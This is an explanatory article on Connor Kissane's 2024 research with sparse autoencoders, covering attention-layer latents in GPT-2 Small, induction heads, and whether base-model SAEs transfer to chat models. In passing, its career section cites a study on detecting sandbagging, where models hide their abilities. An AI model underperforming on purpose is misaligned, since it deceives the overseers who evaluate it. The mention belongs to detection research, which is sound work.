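# Connor Kissane's research on sparse autoencoders for attention layers and chat models

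## Who is Connor Kissane, and what is a sparse autoencoder?

Connor Kissane is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. His 2024 publications are mostly about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Kissane and his co-authors trained SAEs on attention layers, the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another. Later they tested whether an SAE made for a raw language model still works on the chat assistant that developers build from it. They were optimistic about SAEs at the start of the year, but by November they thought it much less likely that one SAE, trained once, would serve for every question.

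### Career and publications

Kissane came to this work through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. Kissane was in the winter 2023–24 cohort, in interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's group. Nanda suggested the attention project and supervised it with Arthur Conmy, while Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski led the work. The four co-wrote most of the posts.

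- Early 2024: a post from a two-week research sprint applies SAEs to the second attention layer of a two-layer model.
- 3 February 2024: *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* extends the method to every layer of GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model from OpenAI.
- 6 March 2024: robertzk (2024), in *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs*, uses Kissane's SAEs to describe what each attention head in that model seems to do. The username is Krzyzanowski's.
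- June 2024: Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, gather the attention results into a paper. Kissane and colleagues published it at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.
- July 2024: *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that an SAE from one version of a model often works on the other.
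- 29 September 2024: *Base LLMs refuse too* shows that models turn down some harmful requests even before chat training.
- Late October 2024: *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* releases a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns from two models at once. It reproduces the main results of Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic.
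- 7 November 2024: *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* finds that the text used to train an SAE largely decides whether it can represent a chat model's refusals.

According to the contribution statements, Kissane trained the attention paper's SAEs on the two small models and did the case studies of individual circuits. Krzyzanowski read through all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and built a tool for tracing computations, while Joseph Bloom trained the SAE on a larger model, Gemma-2B. Kissane did a larger share of the later work, running all the experiments for the July, September and October posts and writing them up. By December 2025 he and Bloom were both at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the author list in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect models that hide their abilities.

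### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. All the models in Kissane's experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it, so the vector at each position is a running total of the layers' outputs so far. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

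Most layers have two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Attention consists of several heads working side by side. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token so far, takes a vector of content from each, and outputs the weighted sum. If the text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again, a head can give a high weight to what followed the first "black", which helps the model predict "board".

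Each layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers. These outputs are concatenated into a vector of 768 numbers, which a linear map then projects into the residual stream. Kissane's attention SAEs work on the concatenated vector before the linear map, and "attention output" here refers to that vector. For the chat-model experiments, he used the residual stream at a middle layer instead.

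### Why neurons and heads are hard to read

Neurons in a language model tend to respond in several unrelated contexts rather than to a single concept, a property called polysemanticity. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. For example, one head in GPT-2 Small both copies digits and completes web addresses. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suggest that superposition may be the cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space that involves many neurons.

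A flat plane is enough to show how that could work. Two neurons give two axes, so at one concept per neuron there is room for two. Now put three in, as arrows of length one set 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \mathbf{d}_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The first neuron takes the value 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for either of the others, so it has no single meaning on its own. But as long as only one concept occurs at a time, the two neurons' values together identify it. Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and such spaces contain enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions.

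If superposition is roughly right, directions are the sensible unit of analysis, and researchers use SAEs to find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder, the researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and records the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one chosen place in the model for each token. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

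The SAE has two halves. Its encoder compares $\mathbf{x}$ with a long list of learned patterns, by taking the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each pattern $\mathbf{w}_i$ and adding a learned offset $c_i$. It then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+c_i)$$

The number $f_i$ says how strongly pattern $i$ is present. The decoder holds a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each pattern, multiplies it by $f_i$, and adds everything up. A direction together with its activation is a latent. (The attention paper says "feature" for the same thing.) With a constant bias vector $\mathbf{b}$, and an error term $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ for whatever the SAE fails to capture, the original activation is

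$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Everything on the right except the error term is the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

The three arrows in the plane make a tiny SAE if they serve as both patterns and directions and all the offsets are zero. For the first concept, (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. When the first two concepts are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE activates the right two latents but rebuilds the vector at half its proper size. Packing this many directions into a small space works only when few of them are active at once.

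So training has to reward two things, and the loss adds them together:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer latents but reconstruct the activation less accurately. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of latents, which would be accurate but no easier to interpret than the neurons. The directions also need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. The attention paper therefore sets every direction to length one.

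The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present, even when it has found the right direction. Suppose the activation is exactly $a$ units of one latent's direction, with no bias. The loss is then $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best allowed value is $f=0$, and the SAE misses the concept completely. Newer designs, such as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, control sparsity differently, but Kissane's 2024 experiments mostly use the plain ReLU version.

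Real SAEs are larger than the toy example. For the November post, he trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba whose residual stream has 1,024 numbers. Each SAE was trained on 400 million tokens, and the one for Mistral-7B, a bigger model, needed 800 million. Training at this scale is expensive, which is a large part of why it matters whether an SAE can be used on more than one model.

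Training does not label the latents. To find out what a latent represents, Kissane and colleagues look at a dashboard showing the passages that activate it most, a sample of passages that activate it less, and the next tokens it makes more likely. They then judge by eye whether there is a pattern. They did this for 30 randomly chosen latents per layer, excluding "dead" ones that never activate. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that human judgment may be flawed.

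### How to score one

Three numbers recur in all of this work, and none of them measures whether the latents mean anything.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with an L0 of 20 represents a typical activation using 20 of its many thousands of directions.

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with that of a very lazy alternative, which guesses the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ every time:

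$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a batch of tokens. At 80%, a fifth of the variation is missing, and this measure does not show whether the model's performance depends on that fifth.

Loss recovered addresses exactly that. The researcher runs the language model, swaps the real activations for the SAE's reconstruction partway through (this is "splicing in"), and lets the remaining layers carry on. The model's loss is its average cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. Splicing usually raises it. For comparison the researcher also sets the activations to zero, and computes

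$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if the clean loss were 2.0, the spliced loss 2.4 and the zeroed loss 10.0, the SAE would recover 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%, of the loss. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

A score of 95% is less impressive than it sounds. In this example, the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4, which means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by a third, from about 13.5% to about 9%. The score is still high because it is measured against zeroing the residual stream at a middle layer, which erases everything the earlier layers wrote at that point. Almost any reconstruction does better than that. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* calls the baseline "very unrealistic" for this reason and suggests instead measuring how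 much training compute the damage is equivalent to.

The baseline also differs between models. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one SAE raises the loss of Qwen's chat model by 0.280 and another raises the loss of the base model by 0.274. These increases are nearly equal, but the scores are 97.11% and 98.07% because zeroing raises the base model's loss more. Comparisons between attention SAEs and residual-stream SAEs are even less reliable. Zeroing one attention layer removes a single contribution and leaves the rest of the stream in place, so the denominator is usually much smaller and the same rise in loss lowers the score by far more percentage points.

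### Base models, chat models and refusal

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions, usually in a fixed template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The two models have the same architecture but different weights, and how much the weights differ varies between model families.

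Base models and chat models are not always clearly distinct. After *Base LLMs refuse too* came out, the researcher Lawrence Chan commented that the makers of Gemma 2 had filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data, and that Qwen2, the successor to one of the models in the study, had seen instruction-following examples during pre-training. Kissane and his co-authors added this point to the paper's limitations. The paper also covers LLaMA 1 7B, whose pre-training data predates ChatGPT and which Kissane considered a "pure base model".

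Much of the chat-model work relies on the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It is a chat model's average residual-stream activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. In his November post, Kissane takes both averages at the last token of the prompt, in the layer on which he trained the SAEs.

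## What do sparse autoencoders find in attention layers?

Most of the latents that Kissane and colleagues found in attention layers have a meaning that a person can describe, such as "this text is about pets" or "'board' comes next, because it followed this word last time". The team used the latents to form hypotheses about GPT-2 Small, and tested several of them with experiments that do not involve SAEs. The tested hypotheses are the most solid part of the work, because the evidence for them does not depend on how good the SAEs are.

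### Which head, and which word?

Training an SAE on the joined outputs of all the heads in an attention layer lets it find concepts that several heads write together, which one SAE per head would miss. The heads also stay easy to tell apart, because each one fills its own part of the joined output. In GPT-2 Small, the first 64 numbers come from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on. An SAE on the layer's final output would make it hard to tell the heads apart, because a linear map has already mixed them.

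A latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has the same layout, so it can be cut into one slice per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the latent. Dividing by the total gives head $k$'s share:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert\mathbf{d}_{i,j}\rVert}$$

In a layer with three heads, slice lengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 give shares of 57%, 43% and 0%. This head attribution uses only the SAE's weights, so it takes little compute and is the same for every text.

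To see what happened on one particular token, the team used direct feature attribution (DFA). Before the offset and the ReLU, a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder pattern $\mathbf{w}_i$ with the joined vector, and a dot product splits into slices as well. Head $k$ contributes $\mathbf{w}_{i,k}\cdot\mathbf{z}_k$, where $\mathbf{z}_k$ is the head's output. That output is itself a weighted sum of content vectors $\mathbf{v}_{k,s}$ from the tokens so far, so the contribution splits again by source token:

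$$\mathbf{w}_{i,k}\cdot\mathbf{z}_k=\sum_s a_{k,s}\,(\mathbf{w}_{i,k}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{k,s})$$

Here $a_{k,s}$ is the head's attention weight on token $s$. Suppose the weights on "board" and another token are 0.9 and 0.1, and the dot products are 3 and −1, respectively. Then "board" contributes 2.7 to the latent and the other token contributes −0.1.

DFA's split is exact, but it treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows which token supplied the information but not why the head attended to that token. Krzyzanowski's circuit tool repeats this step to trace a latent back through earlier attention layers. The tool cannot trace through MLPs because their outputs do not split into a sum in this way.

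### How readable are the latents?

The table gives results for four of the team's 14 SAEs. GELU-2L is the two-layer model from the first sprint. Nanda had trained it for interpretability research. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 1 of GELU-2L is its second and last layer.

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable latents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
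| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

On average across GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, 80% of the sampled latents were rated interpretable. Each layer's percentage is based on 30 latents, so the intervals are wide and a ten-point gap between two layers means little. Two of the paper's authors did the rating, but they set a fairly high bar by requiring a clear pattern in all of a latent's top 20 examples and in the weaker ones too.

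These percentages also exclude dead latents, which make up between 5% (layer 4) and 84% (layer 11) of each SAE, according to *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. Only about a tenth of the latents in the layer 11 SAE are both alive and interpretable.

The pattern found for a latent can be readable but incomplete. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) followed Kissane's training recipe on GPT-2 Small, but with one SAE per head. Instead of reading examples, they used the model's weights to extract rules for which pairs of tokens activate a latent and which tokens suppress it. For example, one latent seems to detect the end of a web address, but if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws the head's attention away and weakens the latent. A list of the latent's strongest examples would never show this, since it contains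 only cases where the latent is active. Such distractors appear in 5 to 25% of the texts that match a latent's main pattern, so many dashboard descriptions probably leave out exceptions.

### Three families of latents

Three families of latents appeared in every model the team studied. Induction latents predict that a sequence will repeat. Local-context latents are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end, such as a question that starts with "Which". High-level context latents, such as one for pets, can stay active for most of a text. All three depend on information from earlier tokens, as one would expect from attention.

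Kissane examined the "board" latent in GELU-2L most closely. It activates on the second occurrence of a token that "board" followed the first time. He compared it with a simple text search for that pattern:

- When the latent was strongly active, the pattern was nearly always there. Weak activations included many false positives.
- In a million tokens, the search found 68 cases where the latent should have been active and was not. Kissane checked all of them by hand, and in each one "board" was clearly not the right prediction.

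He also ruled out two other explanations. In random repeated text, the latent activated only where "board" came next, so it doesn't respond to every repeated sequence. Given a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", the model strongly predicts "board", but the latent stayed off until Kissane put "chalkboard" earlier in the text, so predicting "board" isn't enough to activate it.

The latent also affects the model's predictions. When Kissane removed it, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from predictions where "board" was the correct next token. DFA traced 94% of the variance in the latent's activation to a single head, 1.6 (layer 1, head 6), which mostly copied information from earlier "board" tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), the team's first post, reports that head 1.6 also behaves as an induction head on random text, attending to the token that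 followed the current token's previous occurrence.

Krzyzanowski then searched for more latents of this kind. He took the 586 with at least 60% of their head attribution on head 1.6 and checked whether each activated when its token was due to repeat. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 in a control group. The 586 make up about 5% of the live latents, which worried the team. If a model needs one induction latent for each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and other families of latents work the same way, SAEs may have to be impractically large.

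Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suggest a different reading in *HeadVis*, an Anthropic study of attention heads. A head that copies any token writes many directions, but an SAE latent can write only one, so the SAE has to split copying into separate latents even if it is really one behaviour. On this view, the hundreds of induction latents reflect the SAE's format more than the model, which seems plausible because nearly all of them come from one head.

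In GPT-2 Small, the team also found latents that continue a number sequence, repeat a name from earlier in the text, or suppress a word that has already appeared. Most of these matched mechanisms other researchers had already described, but one that completes phrases like "two and a half" did not. This was surprising because the task seems to require combining two conditions (a number, then "and"), which one would expect an MLP to do.

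### What does each head in GPT-2 Small do?

Krzyzanowski took the ten latents with the highest attribution to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and looked for a common theme. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly handle single words and short phrases. The themes grow more abstract up to about layer 9, where one head tracks things like actions done to eyes, and heads in the last layer mostly handle grammar again. His descriptions agreed with earlier findings about several heads, though he mostly did not know beforehand which heads other researchers had studied.

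For 14 heads, all ten latents were closely related. The team concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They called this a lower bound because the 14 heads might have other jobs that appear only in the thousands of latents the team didn't examine.

I would not rely on this count as a bound, though, because it also depends on how broadly the reader defines a job. All ten latents for head 5.10 track the topic of the text. Krzyzanowski counted the head as multi-purpose because the topics were unrelated, but tracking the topic could equally be one job.

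Luger and colleagues had the same difficulty with a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The head picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also does other things, such as following a dialogue between two speakers. These behaviours have similar structures, but each involves a different set of latents, so it was unclear whether the head had one job or many. After examining which latents make the head attend, Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general job, finding content that the model has marked as relevant, but they are not sure.

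Other heads are easier to classify, such as 10.2, which copies digits and completes web addresses. Kissane inferred these two jobs from the head's top latents, then tested them without an SAE by writing artificial prompts for each and zeroing the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. Haiku 3.5 also has an early head with several jobs. It links the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and connects each line break to an earlier one. This is good evidence that both small and large models have heads with several unrelated jobs, but the 90% figure is a rough estimate for one small model.

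### Why are there two induction heads in one layer?

Language models have many induction heads, and it was unclear why. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane compared their top latents and noticed that those of 5.1 activated only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while one matching token was usually enough for those of 5.5.

To test this without SAEs, he measured each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that induction would predict. On random repeated sequences, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with only a one-token match. Head 5.1 scored under 0.3 with a one-token match and over 0.7 with longer matches.

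He then took real text with long matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, leaving a match of only one token. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Checks of how much each head raises the correct prediction and what the heads attend to in ordinary text gave consistent results.

This is the cleanest of the three investigations. The idea came from the SAEs, but the evidence for it does not depend on them. However, it explains only one pair of heads, and why models have so many induction heads remains mostly an open question. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already seen long-match induction in a two-layer model, but both heads they studied did it, with no division of labour between them. Kissane and Krzyzanowski did not know of that work when they made their observation.

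### How does the model tell John from Mary?

The third investigation concerns a well-known test sentence, "After John and Mary went to the store ...", which should end with "Mary". In a 2023 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out most of how GPT-2 Small completes it. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" is repeated. A second group moves that information to the end of the sentence, where it directs a third group to copy "Mary". The first group's output includes a signal about the position of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the signal encodes.

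Kissane split layer 5's attention output at the second "John" into latents plus the SAE's error, and removed the latents one at a time. After each removal he measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Hundreds of latents were active at that position on at least one prompt, but only three had much effect on the logit difference. On their dashboards, all three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier stood next to "and". Two responded when the token had come before "and", and one when it had come after. So perhaps the signal was simply which side of "and" the repeated name had been on.

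He tested this by running the model on one prompt and replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. This test did not use an SAE either.

- One alteration changed all the names, added filler at the start and added more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name. It kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs.
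- The other changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept just 43%.

That is strong evidence that "and" matters far more than absolute position or distance, but I doubt that "and" is the whole signal. With five other replacements for "and", the model kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). Changing the names had little effect, so the names can hardly explain what remained. More likely, the model treats words like "plus" as partial substitutes for "and".

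The SAEs could not cover the whole circuit. Before the analysis, Kissane spliced in each layer's SAE and checked whether the model could still do the task. It could with the SAEs for layers 1 to 6, but those for layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered the logit difference. The SAEs for layers 9 to 11 raised it, but they also shifted the model's overall predictions a lot, so they were probably disrupting its computation. The circuit's second and third groups of heads are in layers 7 to 11. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these layers need a separate latent for each name, and that most names are too rare in the training text for an SAE to learn.

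### Why does a head attend where it does?

The main gap in this work comes from DFA, which does not explain how heads choose where to attend. The one partial exception is a single path in the John-and-Mary circuit, where Kissane rewrote both sides of the attention calculation in terms of latents. Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variance in the attention score. This analysis also showed that the heads Wang and colleagues had credited with steering attention away from the repeated name sometimes steer it towards the other name.

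Anthropic's interpretability team found the same gap. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results on an 18-layer model, which they ask readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They confirmed that attention-output SAEs give readable latents, including induction ones, but found the latents less useful than expected for tracing computations and no help in explaining how attention patterns form. They prefer a multitoken transcoder, a related network that predicts an attention layer's output from its input. It shows where each piece of information came from as well as where it ended up, but it uses the model's own attention patterns, so it does not explain them either. When they tried to break attention patterns into simple parts directly, they recovered little besides induction.

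By 2026 the same team could often answer the question for a single head. Luger and colleagues split the attention between two tokens into pairs of latents, one from each token. In a poem, one Haiku 3.5 head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair is a latent for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a latent for a line break that follows an "ee" sound, so the head does induction on rhymes.

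This works one example at a time and does not always give a general rule. The head that links the halves of a year attends strongly only for years up to 1986, and the individual examples showed no sign of this cut-off.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt the whole layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they trained thousands of small heads to imitate each attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each small head writes one direction, like an SAE latent. The method also learns new attention patterns, which the small heads share in groups (of 64 in Pythia-160M). In 24 automated readability comparisons with attention-output SAEs on Pythia, the small heads won 6, lost 3 and tied 15. This method has an advantage over Kissane's SAEs because it includes attention patterns in the explanation with no obvious loss of readability.

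### Do the findings hold in larger models?

Nearly all of the team's case studies come from GPT-2 Small, which has about 100 million parameters, or the even smaller GELU-2L. The team trained one SAE on Gemma-2B but did no separate investigation of that model. Later studies suggest that the general findings hold in larger models, where readable latents, induction and multi-purpose heads all appear. Those studies did not repeat the "and" experiment or the comparison of 5.1 with 5.5, though Kissane did see hints of a similar split between induction heads in GPT-2 Medium.

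It is less clear whether models spread single concepts over several heads, a possibility that was part of the reason for joining the heads' outputs. The "Which" latent in GELU-2L draws on three heads, but the team could not tell whether they perform one function together or three slightly different ones.

When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each unit of their transcoder to a single head, it needed two to four times as many active units for the same accuracy, and the units were harder to read. In work by He and colleagues, about a quarter of the small heads they trained correspond to several of the model's own heads. Both results support the idea that a single function can be spread across several heads, though they are averages over many units. Luger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 update, still suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language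 model.

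## Does a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model work on the chat model?

A base model's SAE usually works on the chat model: with it spliced in, the chat model predicts text almost as well as it does with an SAE of its own. Kissane and colleagues reported this in July 2024, and later studies found the same in several newer model families. However, a model can predict text well even when the SAE misses some of its activity. The base SAE captures less of the chat model's activity than a chat SAE does, and the missing part may include some of what makes the model an assistant.

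### The July 2024 experiment

Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained SAEs in pairs, one on a base model and one on its chat version, for Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma v1 2B. They trained each SAE on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Kissane then spliced each SAE into both models of its pair and tested it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile.

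| Model tested | Loss without SAE | Loss with own SAE | Loss with other model's SAE | Explained variance, own SAE | Explained variance, other SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 68.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen base | 2.29 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemma v1 chat | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |
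| Gemma v1 base | 2.11 | 2.56 | 98.30 | 77.6% | −266,213% |

On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%, and the chat SAE by about 8%. The difference is small, but the base SAE uses more latents (an L0 of 126, compared with 101) and explains less of the variance.

SAEs transfer less well from the chat model to the base model. The chat SAE raises the loss of Mistral's base model by 0.28, more than twice the 0.12 from the base model's own SAE. With Qwen, the two SAEs raise the loss by nearly the same amount, but the chat SAE uses twice as many latents (44 against 22). This matters less in practice because the base model comes first and people want to reuse its SAE on the chat model.

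Qwen's chat model predicts better with the base SAE spliced in than with the chat SAE, even though the base SAE explains far less variance. One possible explanation is that the base SAE drops some of what chat training added and so pushes the model back towards its base version, which is better at predicting ordinary text. Consistent with this, splicing in the base SAE reduced the chat model's loss on users' prompts from 4.20 to 3.69. The explanation can't be complete, because Mistral's own chat SAE also slightly reduced the loss on prompts. If it is partly right, loss on web text is a poor test of whether a base SAE captures what is specific to a chat model.

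The chat model's own replies are a fairer test. Kissane had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and spliced in the SAEs only while it was replying. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. The base SAE again did nearly as well, but both raised the loss much more than they had on web text. The gap was wider with Qwen, where the loss was 1.20 with the chat SAE and 1.31 with the base SAE.

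### Where the transfer fails

All the numbers in the table exclude activations with unusual norms. Base SAEs reconstruct these outliers very badly in the chat model, as do chat SAEs in the base model. The outliers make up less than 0.25% of tokens in every model tested. Most occur at the token that marks the start of a text, and others occur at line breaks or tokens near the start. Attention can carry information from these positions to later tokens, so one bad reconstruction can affect the rest of the text. With the outliers included, the base SAE's explained variance on Mistral's chat model falls from 60.9% to 32.2%, though the loss rises only from 1.80 to 1.84.

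Kissane fixed this by training the base SAE a little further on the chat model's activations. For Mistral he used 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train an SAE from scratch. With the outliers still included, the updated SAE reached a loss of 1.81 and explained 65.4% of the variance, while using fewer latents than the chat SAE (86 versus 101). For Qwen, training on 2.5 million tokens gave a slightly better loss than the chat SAE's. The team did not check whether the updated latents were as readable as those of an SAE trained from scratch, so the fix may have drawbacks that these scores don't measure.

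The SAE does much worse on Gemma v1 2B, and leaving out the outliers does not help. The explained variance is negative, which means that the reconstruction is further from the actual activations than a constant guess. Tom Lieberum, a researcher at Google, had found that the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than is normal after fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues attributed the failure to this difference. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one failed pair, and they did not try the low-compute repair on that pair.

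### Is 99% of the loss recovered a good score?

The base SAE recovers 98.9% of the loss on Mistral's chat model, but this score is measured against zeroing the activations, a baseline that makes almost any SAE look good. Even in the failed Gemma transfer, the base SAE recovers 25% of the chat model's loss. The loss with that SAE in place is 10.12, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 25,000.

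The team knew this. Conmy said of a different SAE paper that he and his co-authors kept the baseline mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, has made the strongest version of the criticism by asking how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE. He estimates that splicing one SAE into the residual stream usually leaves a model no better than one trained with a tenth of the original compute, and often a hundredth. The best result he knew of was an OpenAI SAE with 16 million latents, which left GPT-4 equivalent to a model trained with about a tenth of its compute. The damage looks small on the usual scale because loss gets harder to reduce as models improve, so raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0.

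Commenters mostly accepted this. One agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly high numbers, but also wanted to measure how well people can explain the latents. Another thought SAEs could be useful despite the damage, and that researchers should judge them by what they help with. Conmy pointed out that the compute measure takes a lot of resources to calculate, because it requires knowing how smaller models perform.

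Bushnaq's point is more about SAEs in general than about transfer. On a given chat model, the base SAE and the chat SAE have the same baseline, so a better measure would not change which of them does less damage. But the point does show that an SAE can transfer well and still badly damage both models. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base SAE for Gemma 2 2B raises the loss by 0.86 on the base model and 0.89 on the chat model. The SAE transfers almost perfectly, but the typical probability of the correct token falls by more than half in both models.

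### Does it hold for newer models?

The most direct follow-up is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model, nearly all trained on base models. To check transfer, the team trained a few SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with the base SAEs on 1,024 of the chat model's replies. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did but explained less of the variance, as in Mistral. Conmy and Nanda worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication, but it does show that the transfer failure in Gemma v1 does not hold for all of Google's models.

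In *Llama Scope* (2024), an SAE trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raises the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The paper points out that the smaller increase does not mean the SAE suits the chat model better. The chat model was tested on conversations, which may be easier to predict even when the SAE degrades the model.

Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and transfer may be worse near the end of a model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and chat SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Base SAEs worked about as well as chat SAEs at five of the six layers tested, but clearly worse at layer 27, the deepest.

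Researchers now often rely on this transfer without testing it again. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then used it to study chat conversations in versions of the model that had been trained further. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Gemma Scope's base SAEs to the Gemma 2 9B chat model, citing the July post and Gemma Scope as justification.

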